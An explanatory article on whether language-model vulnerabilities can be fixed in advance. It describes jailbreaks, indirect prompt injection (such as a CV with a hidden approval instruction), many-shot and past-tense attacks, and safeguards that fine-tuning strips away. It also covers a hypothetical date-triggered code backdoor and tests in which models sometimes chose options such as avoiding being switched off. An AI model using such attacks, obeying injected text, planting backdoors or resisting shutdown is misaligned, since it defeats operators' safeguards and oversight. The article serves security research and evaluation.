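# Whether the vulnerabilities of language models can be fixed in advance

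## Language models, their safeguards and the ways they are attacked

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants, coding tools and software agents that carry out tasks for a user all run on such models. How a model responds to an input depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets by training and then stores in a file. The weights stop changing when training ends, and the result is called a static model. A vulnerability is a property of a model that lets some input produce behaviour its developer meant to prevent. Any vulnerability in a static model is already there on the day of release, but people keep finding new ones for months, so some researchers describe the vulnerabilities of static models as "virtually dynamic". The practical question is whether a developer can find and fix them before release or has to deal with them as people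 discover them.

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5, having doubled the staff working on its safeguards against cyberattack misuse in the previous month. By 12 June the US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past those safeguards by prompting the model in a particular way. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained an additional filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored access on 1 July. Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models could do everything the report had demonstrated, and concluded that the bypass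 gave attackers little extra help. It considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to such attacks.

### From weights to words

Training starts from a model that produces gibberish. An algorithm runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts its weights a little at a time, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. Debar, Laskov and colleagues (2024) stress in *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* that this first stage is not aimed at any particular task. Later stages use example answers and ratings of the model's own answers to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows most instructions and declines some.

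In use, software cuts the user's text (the prompt) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The model combines these numbers with its weights and computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called the temperature. If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 5 and 3, the first has a probability of about 88% at T = 1 and about 98% at T = 0.5. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

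The random draw matters for safety. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time when given a forbidden request. Someone who tries it once will almost certainly see a refusal, but about ten of 10,000 identical requests will get an answer that begins in some other way. The weights stay the same across all these requests. Debar and colleagues therefore distinguish attacks on the training data, which alter a model permanently, from attacks through the prompt, which affect one session and leave the model unchanged unless the developer later trains on the conversation.

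### One request and the layers around it

People almost always use a language model as part of a deployed system, which also includes its instructions, filters, tools, memory and users. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that has permission to write to a database. Safeguards can also differ between systems that use the same model. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A request that Fable 5 blocks may therefore go through on Mythos 5.

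Developers combine safeguards because each one fails some of the time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company began to release its GPT-6 Astra model, describes three kinds: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it (smaller AI systems that sort text into permitted and forbidden) and detection after the fact. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining requests, roughly one in twelve.

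An innocent request shows how the layers fit together. The administrator of a charity's website pastes a day's server log into an assistant, asks whether anyone has been trying to guess passwords, and wants the address responsible blocked if so. The sequence below combines measures that Anthropic and OpenAI have described, though a given product may not have all of them, or have them in this order.

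The provider checks the account first. OpenAI gives accounts it judges to be higher-risk a stricter version of the model, which refuses a wider range of security questions. The administrator has no history that suggests higher risk, so the ordinary rules apply and the text goes to an input classifier. Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block classes log analysis as benign and attacks on passwords as "high-risk dual use", a category the company intends to block for now. The classifier therefore has to distinguish a question about an attack from a request for help with one. Anthropic set it to err on the side of blocking, a "safety margin" that stops some harmless requests so as to miss fewer harmful ones. If the classifier blocks the administrator's question by mistake, the administrator sees a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers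 instead.

The request then reaches the model, whose refusal training should let it through. While the model writes, a small classifier called a probe can check its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. OpenAI has used such classifiers since GPT-5.6. When the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines it. Other classifiers check the finished output.

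To block an address, the model must call a tool that changes the site's firewall. The operator can limit what the tool can do or require a person's approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes instructions for when an agent should stop and ask its user. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, adding these instructions cut the rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra.

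The last safeguard is monitoring, which takes place both while the agent works and afterwards. It can reveal misuse that no single exchange would, as when a user spreads a harmful project over several sessions or accounts so that each step looks permissible. But unlike the filters in front of the model, monitoring can come too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions runs alongside the agent, and the company warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

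The layers protect better together when they fail on different inputs. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks, together they would miss 0.1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same attacks. For biological risks, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

### Kinds of attack and how to count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, whereas a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it knew of no universal jailbreak for the model and classed everything reported until then as minor, meaning that the attacker got only into the safety margin. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, and people can disagree about what counts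 as a jailbreak. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of Fable 5 giving information on explosives and other sensitive subjects. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak, since a true one would have to defeat the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. Under the broader definition used here, it was a jailbreak if the safeguards were meant to block that information.

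Prompt injection places instructions in material that a model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The recruiter did nothing wrong and may never notice. Security researchers call this form indirect; in the direct form, users themselves try to override the developer's instructions. The charity's server log poses the same problem on a small scale, because any log contains some text that strangers typed.

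The terms "jailbreak" and "injection" overlap. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who catalogued 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences, count an injection as a jailbreak only if it breaks an explicit safety policy. They would not count the doctored CV, because the recruiter asked for applications to be scored and the hidden sentence only skews the result. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has published a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine learning, but writers still define the terms differently, so figures from two studies may not refer to the same thing.

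Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. Anthropic tested the first "Constitutional Classifiers", filters that read both a model's input and its output, and measured a rate of 86% without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters thus stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

A low success rate per attempt can make a defence look stronger than it is, because attackers may try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, that gives 14% after 15 attempts and 63% after 100. OpenAI reports that the security company Gray Swan tested models on 1,810 selected prompt injections and estimated the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5%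 for Astra. Astra's figure would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attempts are neither, so the conversion is only a rough guide.

Who chose the attacks matters just as much. A fixed list of test prompts measures resistance to attacks somebody has already thought of. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attempt for the particular defence and may revise it after every answer. OpenAI runs both kinds of test on its models. In the adaptive one, the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed, so allowing more attempts makes the test harder. The company ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in the product, so the results are little evidence of how often users succeed against the deployed system. A model's refusal of plainly worded harmful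 requests is also little evidence that it will refuse disguised ones. Mia and colleagues found that deliberate attacks could still succeed against models with strong safety training.

### Why a model has no faulty line to correct

Makers of ordinary software also patch faults after release. When an online shop accepts an order for minus three books and pays the customer, a programmer can trace the fault to a line that should have checked the quantity, correct it without changing the rest of the program, and run a test to confirm that the shop now rejects every negative number.

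Sometimes programmers can close a whole class of faults in this way. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases, and in an SQL injection an attacker types such commands into a field meant for something else, such as a name. A carelessly written program passes them to the database, which carries them out. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that such a remedy cannot be applied to language models. A model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on as one sequence of tokens, and it only predicts the next token. Developers can train it to give some passages less authority, but an unusual input may defeat this learned tendency. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. His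 argument is based on how present models work and does not settle what a different design of the surrounding system could achieve.

Jailbreaks present a similar difficulty. A model's tendency to refuse arises from the joint effect of very many weights, which also take part in everything else the model does, so no line in the weights file contains the rule "refuse to write malware". A developer can try to correct a failure by training the model further on examples of the right behaviour, but that changes many weights at once and can shift behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's refusal tests on biology questions may show such a shift. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the score for safe answers to the most dangerous requests rose from 0.943 to 0.998, while the score for not refusing harmless ones fell from 0.989 to 0.978. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot establish that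 one change caused the other. Adding a filter outside the model avoids retraining it, but the classifier that stopped the Amazon technique also flags harmless coding requests more often.

A programmer can call the shop's behaviour a fault because everyone knows what a shop should do. Debar and colleagues observe that a general-purpose model has no such narrow task, which makes it hard to address every security implication beforehand. They recommend checks before release, and monitoring and updates afterwards.

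The contrast with conventional software is one of degree. Software makers do not find every bug before release either, and David C notes that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, did not peak until around 2010. Anthropic says that no software is immune to vulnerabilities, but that people can generally find and patch them more easily than jailbreaks. A deployed language model system also contains plenty of conventional code, whose bugs can be fixed in the usual way.

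### Who can still apply a patch

A patch here means a change that a developer makes after a model's release to block a known vulnerability. Whether the patch reaches users depends on where the model's weights are stored.

With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send prompts over the internet. Anthropic could therefore withdraw Fable 5 from all its users, put a new classifier in front of it and restore access 19 days after the suspension. Users did not have to install anything and could not keep the old version.

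The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, which anyone may download, run on their own machines and pass on. If someone later finds a vulnerability, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall existing copies or make anyone replace them. Most of the protective layers around the administrator's request also disappear, because whoever runs the copy decides whether to use classifiers or monitor users. The effects of refusal training remain in the published weights, although Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list further training by others among the ways a model loses its safeguards. Theft would put a hosted model in much the same position. OpenAI encrypts its stored copies of Astra and restricts access to them.

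## What stays fixed and what changes once a model is trained

*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024), by Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues at the German research institute fortiss and IBM Research, examines how the developer of a product based on a language model could argue that it meets the security duties in the EU's AI Act. The paper considers only models that nobody trains any further. It describes the vulnerabilities of such a model as "fundamentally static" but "virtually dynamic", because the attack surface (all the inputs an attacker could exploit) "cannot be approximated". This is one of the paper's two grounds for telling developers to expect incidents.

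They give three reasons. Logging a model's behaviour and analysing its internals takes a lot of resources and explains little, because the models are so large and dense. Companies that build on somebody else's model can usually see only its inputs and outputs, or a limited part of its design. And nobody knows beforehand how much the guardrails will cover, because inputs and outputs can combine in so many ways and the surrounding software differs between products.

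These reasons mostly concern what people can find out. Limited access constrains a particular developer, but not someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Better interpretability could reduce the cost of internal analysis and make it more informative. Together, the reasons show that the attack surface is hard to map, but not that it is impossible to approximate. Only the remark about surrounding software concerns something that changes after release.

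The word "dynamic" also changes meaning between the group's papers. *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning for EUAIA Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) uses it to describe the challenge for developers, who must keep adapting their defences to new attacks. In *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), it describes the architecture of the models. A developer who wants to fix vulnerabilities in advance needs to know whether it is the attacks or the architecture that change, and some notation helps to separate the two.

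### The set of vulnerabilities and the part people know

Let θ be the model's weights and S a specification of the outputs that its developer considers unacceptable. Let x be a prompt, meaning here everything the model receives: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the user's latest message. For a threshold probability τ, the set of vulnerabilities is

V = { x : P(output in S | x, θ) ≥ τ }

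If θ, S, τ and the sampling settings stay the same, V stays the same, no matter which prompts people have tried. But K(t), the part of V that people have identified by time t, grows. K(t) differs from person to person, so an attacker may know prompts that the developer does not.

V is finite because every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can take in at once. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens, so K(t) can keep growing for as long as people keep searching. V can be fixed even if a developer can't search it well enough before release.

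The definition needs the threshold τ because the formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of zero. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, every prompt has a tiny chance of producing any given text, so without τ every prompt would belong to V. The more often people will send a prompt, the lower τ needs to be.

Random sampling can also make a fixed model look changeable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plainly harmful requests to four fairly small open-weight models, 20 times each, with four temperature settings and five random seeds. Another model sorted the answers into refusal, partial help and compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests did not always get the same verdict. Results for jailbreak prompts can vary even more. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025),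 nearly one in five prompts received both the lowest and the highest possible score within ten runs.

Someone who gets a refusal on Monday and an answer to the same prompt on Tuesday may therefore have seen two draws from the same probabilities. One refusal also does not show that a prompt is outside V. At τ = 1%, a tester would need about 300 refusals in a row on a single prompt to be 95% confident that its true probability is below the threshold.

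The settings belong in the definition because they change the probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Larsen tested, the share of requests with mixed verdicts rose from 5% at temperature 0 to 24% at temperature 1. The share at temperature 0 should have been zero, because the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Larsen attributes the 5% to graphics processors, whose arithmetic does not repeat exactly, and to inconsistent verdicts by the judging model. Strictly speaking, then, V is fixed only for given hardware and software.

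### Six sources of change

| What changes | Does V change? | What happens to K(t)? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of V | No | It grows |
| Cost of searching V | No | It grows faster or more slowly |
| The deployed system | The model's V does not; the system's own set does | Known prompts may stop or start working in the product |
| The specification S | Yes, although the model behaves as before | Known prompts may join or drop out |
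| The conversation or memory | No, but the model receives a different x | It grows only if somebody notices a failure |
| The weights | Yes | Some entries carry over, and people must test which |

A change in what people know about a model's vulnerabilities, or in the cost of finding them, is easy to mistake for a change in the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares expert-guided and random searches of the same models for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as those that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. On both models that proved susceptible, the expert-guided searches found roughly ten times as many. If such expertise spreads, reports of new jailbreaks will multiply while V stays the same. For models on which the testers found none, they give only a minimum cost of finding one, since an empty K(t) does not imply an empty V.

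The deployed system has its own set, V*, which contains the user messages after which unacceptable output gets past every safeguard. When Anthropic put a new classifier in front of Fable 5, it shrank V* without shrinking the underlying model's V. Similarly, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model but have different V* sets.

Developers can change V* without adding a filter. In *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026), replacing poorly organised instructions and background material with well-structured versions raised agents' mean safety score from 3.15 to 4.95 on the same model. A third version, hardened further, lowered the safety score slightly and raised critical failures from 1.33 to 1.56, so further hardening does not always shrink V*. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that appending a fixed example of safe behaviour to the prompt substantially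 reduced the success of one family of attacks. The weights did not change, but the added example turns each attack into a different x, and fewer of these new prompts lie in V.

Because several parts of a product may change at once, *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of the difference between consecutive versions:

D = P( g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x) )

Here g is the type of outcome the system gives a request, such as answering, abstaining or passing it to a person. If 30 of 1,000 test requests get a different type of outcome after an update, D is 3%, and those 30 are the ones to inspect, though some of the changes may be improvements. D doesn't count requests that are answered both before and after the update, even if the new answer is more dangerous.

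Changing the specification changes which prompts are in V but does not change the model. Anthropic currently holds that Fable 5 should block help with attacks on passwords. If it changed its usage policy to allow such help, every prompt that was in V only for obtaining it would leave V, though the model would respond exactly as before. A stricter policy would add prompts to V, again without changing the model. The argument over whether Pliny's screenshots showed a jailbreak was likewise about S, since nobody disputed what the model had written.

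S also differs between companies. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues count any input as an attack, whatever the user's motive, if it may lead to output unintended by the model's developer, the product's developer or both. A children's library and a poison control centre could use the same model and have different sets V, so neither could simply reuse the other's test results.

Measured vulnerability can also change because the benchmark changed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports that jailbreaks raised models' rate of unsafe responses by an average of 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8% in the previous version. MLCommons warns against reading this as progress, because the two versions used different systems, prompts, attacks and evaluators.

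### Conversations and memory

A model can become easier or harder to misuse as a conversation gets longer, even though its weights stay the same. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks and padded the prompt with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's started at about 80% and fell, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but only to half its starting level according to the results section. The researchers could not separate the models' own behaviour from the effects of any filters the providers ran.

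Realistic context may matter less than this. *CyberDualEval* (2026) kept the agent's earlier work in the context as it moved on to riskier stages of a cybersecurity task, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of correct refusals fell by only 3.9 percentage points. Differences in the models or in the kinds of text could explain the gap between the studies.

Based on such results, *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) proposes treating refusal "as a dynamic process rather than as a static response rule". This describes conversations and makes no claim about what happens inside the model. It is compatible with a fixed V because each turn adds text, which gives the model a new x. A fixed set can contain the transcript after ten turns but not the one after nine.

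Memory extends the same effect over months. An agent with memory stores notes from earlier tasks and adds them to later prompts when they seem relevant. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) fed such agents increasing amounts of ordinary office correspondence, with no attacker involved. After every 200 interactions, they sent the same 40 test requests, without letting the agent store them, and compared the answers with those of an agent that had no memory. They counted a violation only if the agent without memory answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored note. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice answers a diabetic patient's question with details from another patient's file.

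In two simulated offices, the share of test requests that led to such violations reached about 30% to 50% for memory designs that search widely through old notes, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that favours recent exchanges. The researchers had picked requests that were prone to fail, so these figures do not estimate how often violations happen in everyday use. The comparison with a memoryless agent was necessary because violations also accumulated for that agent on the real mailbox of an Enron employee, where the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

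Al-Tawaha and colleagues conclude that memory safety is "a longitudinal property" which a single test cannot capture. That is true if one looks only at the user's request. The full input is a pair (m, u), where m is what the agent retrieves from memory and u is the request. V can contain (m, u) with the memory from June but not with the memory from March, so the same u can become dangerous without any change in V. The performance of a monitor the researchers built is consistent with this reading. It examined only the request and the retrieved notes, before the model had written anything, and caught 97% of the violations in one simulated office and 98% in the other, but it also raised many false alarms. Testing before release remains difficult for developers because the test would have to anticipate what the memory will contain.

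### New weights and copies

Further training changes θ and therefore V. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues restrict their claim to models that receive no more training because, they say, any reasoning about what the guardrails cover would otherwise need new evidence.

The simplest case is a fine-tuned copy, one that somebody has trained further. The original keeps its V, and the copy gets a different set, which can be larger even if the copy's owner intends no harm. *From Models to Services* (2026) recounts earlier work in which researchers broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. They also found that even harmless training data weakened the safeguards.

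Researchers can measure how much of V survives retraining, at least on small models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 models to refuse harmful requests, sent each of them 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 answers per prompt. The share of answers that were not refusals estimates the probability in the definition of V, with non-refusal standing in for unacceptable output. These shares had a correlation of 0.984 between two models that shared their pretraining (the first stage of training) and differed only in the order of the later training examples. When the pretraining was repeated on the same data with a new random seed, the correlation fell to 0.811. Different pretraining data lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779.

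With τ set at 90%, about 75% of the prompts in one model's V also belonged to that of its closest relative. For a model from another pretraining run on the same data, the overlap was 61%. Some of the mismatch is due to chance, because 20 answers are too few to classify a borderline prompt reliably. The models had at most a billion weights, far fewer than commercial ones. The later training was not aimed at any particular failure, so the figures do not show what a targeted patch would do. They do suggest that a list of known jailbreaks remains useful to attackers and defenders after a model is retrained from scratch, but would miss a good part of the new V.

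This limits what we can conclude from tests with old attacks. *JailMeter* (2026) describes a test of 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. The methods generally succeeded less often on the newer models, so those models resist much of the old K(t). It is harder to say whether V as a whole has become smaller, because developers may have trained the newer models against these methods.

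A new version of a model is not always more robust than the last. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used matched automated attacks and found Fable 5 much more robust than Opus 4.8, but a minor update, Fable 5.1, lost most of the gain. The weak points also moved from one category of request to another. The study recommends that operators repeat the evaluation for each version.

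### A hidden date and a longer window

Suppose training has left a model with a hidden behaviour: it writes sound code unless its input mentions the year 2028, in which case it adds a security flaw. The prompts that trigger the flaw have belonged to V since training ended, and a tester could find one in 2026 by typing the later date. The weights do not track the date, so the model can get it only from x, for example from its instructions or a search result. Once 2028 arrived, ordinary use would reach more of these prompts, and the model would seem to its users to have changed, although V had not. V would be just as fixed if the trigger were something nobody could write down in advance, such as the headline of some future event, but the trigger would be much harder to find.

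A longer context window calls for a correction to the definition. Anil et al. (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that works only with very long prompts and became feasible when developers enlarged the window. Some models by then accepted a million tokens or more, as much text as several long novels, according to Anthropic's *many shot jailbreaking*. The attack's effectiveness followed a power law, which can be written as

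−ln p(n) = C · n^(−α)

where p is the probability of the unwanted reply, n measures the length of the attack, and C and α are positive constants that depend on the model and the request. As n grows the right-hand side shrinks and p rises. Take invented values of C = 12 and α = 0.5, with n in thousands of tokens and τ = 10%. Such a prompt enters V at about 27,000 tokens. A window of 8,000 tokens keeps it out and a window of 200,000 lets it in.

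V therefore depends on the set of inputs the system can accept. It grows when that set grows, even if the developer only raises a limit and leaves the weights unchanged. (If the developer extends the window by further training, θ changes too.) The new vulnerabilities are at least partly foreseeable. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) points out that researchers can use the curve to extrapolate how a model would respond to attacks too long for its present window. A developer could make that estimate before enlarging the window.

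### One request in two languages and four time frames

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the idea of a static V. Said and Sani wrote each of 60 harmful requests in English and in Hausa, a West African language, and in four time frames: past, present, future, and a mixture of past and future. They sent the resulting 480 prompts to three models, and an automated judge rated the 1,440 answers. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

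| Model and language | Past | Present | Future | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, English | 16.7 | 61.7 | 63.3 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.1, Hausa | 15.0 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, English | 8.3 | 26.7 | 41.7 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Hausa | 16.7 | 33.3 | 48.3 | 13.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, English | 15.0 | 40.0 | 56.7 | 36.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, Hausa | 21.7 | 48.3 | 76.7 | 31.7 |

Models were least safe with past-tense requests in every row except one. The effect of language varied by model, with Hausa making GPT-5.1 less safe and Claude safer. *PAST2HARM* (2026) attributes the effect of tense to training data. People usually phrase harmful requests in the present tense, so most examples of refusal respond to present-tense requests, and models learn to react partly to the wording.

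Said and Sani conclude that safety is "not a fixed property but a context-dependent state". They point out that the highest figure in the table is 9.2 times the lowest. Those two figures come from different models, but the figures for a single model also vary widely, about fivefold for Claude. Each percentage is based on 60 answers, one per prompt, so small differences may be due to chance. The judge was also imperfect, agreeing with human experts on 86.7% of a sample. None of this undermines the main result that wording matters a great deal.

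However, this result concerns how the model's responses depend on its input. "Past" and "future" refer to the grammar of the request, not to when the researchers sent it. V can contain the past-tense version of a request and not the future-tense one for as long as the model exists. The study uses the word "drift" when a model answers safely in English and unsafely in Hausa, although the model is the same in both cases.

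To detect change over time, someone would have to repeat each prompt several times, months later, on the same version with the same settings. If an outsider found a difference in a hosted model, they still could not tell whether the developer had changed the weights, a filter or the hidden instructions.

The distinction partly helps developers, because a weakness that depends on tense exists before release and a test that varied the tense would have exposed it. Testing only in present-tense English would have missed much of V.

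The study does discuss one change between generations of models. Said and Sani cite work from 2023 in which translating requests into less common languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, and they suggest that developers have since trained their models on such findings. If so, the change came from new weights. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different requests as well as different models.

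## Testing and verifying a model before release

If the set of possible prompts is finite and unchanging, a developer could in principle test every one, but there are far too many to do this in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different prompts of 20 tokens. A machine that tested a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^83 years to finish.

Most possible prompts are gibberish that no ordinary user would type, but testers cannot ignore them. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier attacks that appended meaningless strings of 20 tokens to forbidden requests and succeeded up to 84% of the time, even on commercial models such as GPT-3.5. There are 10^100 such strings for every forbidden request, so a developer has to either test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest, or find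 an argument that covers a huge number of prompts at once.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from some source, such as last month's user traffic, and the model handles all of them safely. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million.

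The bound holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Suppose a trillion of the 10^100 prompts belong to V, the set of vulnerabilities. A random draw would hit one of them with probability 10^−88, so even a billion billion random tests would almost certainly find none. But an attacker chooses prompts deliberately and needs to know only one of the trillion.

The bound also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester misses half of the harmful answers, the bound after a million apparently clean tests doubles to 6 in a million.

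A model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply when another response is sampled. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the highest-scoring token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 responses were randomly sampled per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

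Another model judged these answers, and if it wrongly flagged an average of one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests would have at least one answer flagged after 10,000 draws, even if every answer was harmless. Olmo's low figure suggests that false alarms were much rarer than this, at least for its answers.

Because so many draws are expensive, Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling: they draw from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then correct for the change. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample from this altered version and give each harmful answer a weight:

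w = P(answer | original model) / P(answer | altered model)

Each harmful answer from the altered model gets a weight, which is the original model's probability of giving that answer divided by the altered model's. Harmless answers count as zero. The average weight estimates how often the original model would answer harmfully. For example, if 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give each one, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In the experiments, this method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's parameters, which its developer has.

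However, each estimate applies only to one exact wording. The researchers had another model rephrase the requests in 25 ways, without trying to get past any safeguard. The worst rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

### Forecasting failures beyond the test sample

The rule of three uses only the fact that no test failed, but near misses are also informative. If a few test prompts have a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, a much larger sample will probably include prompts with a higher chance.

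Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turn this idea into a forecast. They first measure, for each test query, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants. (The curve for many-shot jailbreaks has the same form, with the length of the attack in place of the number of queries.) The researchers fit the constants to the ten riskiest test queries and extrapolate.

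For example, suppose one test query in 100 exceeds a probability of 10^−6 and one in 1,000 exceeds 10^−4. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the formula predicts that it will fall by a third again with every tenfold increase in n. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. A test that took one answer from each of 1,000 queries would very likely find nothing.

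Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, using machine-written queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was about fiftyfold because some missed by far more. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safe to release.

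Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes a single calculation. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

All of this assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model, but they did not study the effect of that adaptation. The assumption is more plausible when failures are accidental. In another experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructions for ordinary jobs, such as medical or sales assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as avoiding being switched off. They forecast the highest probability that the model would choose that option under any of tens of thousands of such sets of instructions, with an average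 error of 5 percentage points.

Testers can't use near misses to find a failure if the model produces none, as may be the case with a hidden behaviour that only a specific date sets off. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate the probability of outputs that ordinary testing would never produce. They used very small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with one, two and four layers, and studied single-token outputs. For eight kinds of random input, they selected tokens that the model produced between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

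Some methods search for inputs that make the model more likely to produce a chosen token, then correct for the search by importance sampling. Another method records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may lead to the chosen token, so the method doesn't need to find an actual input that triggers it.

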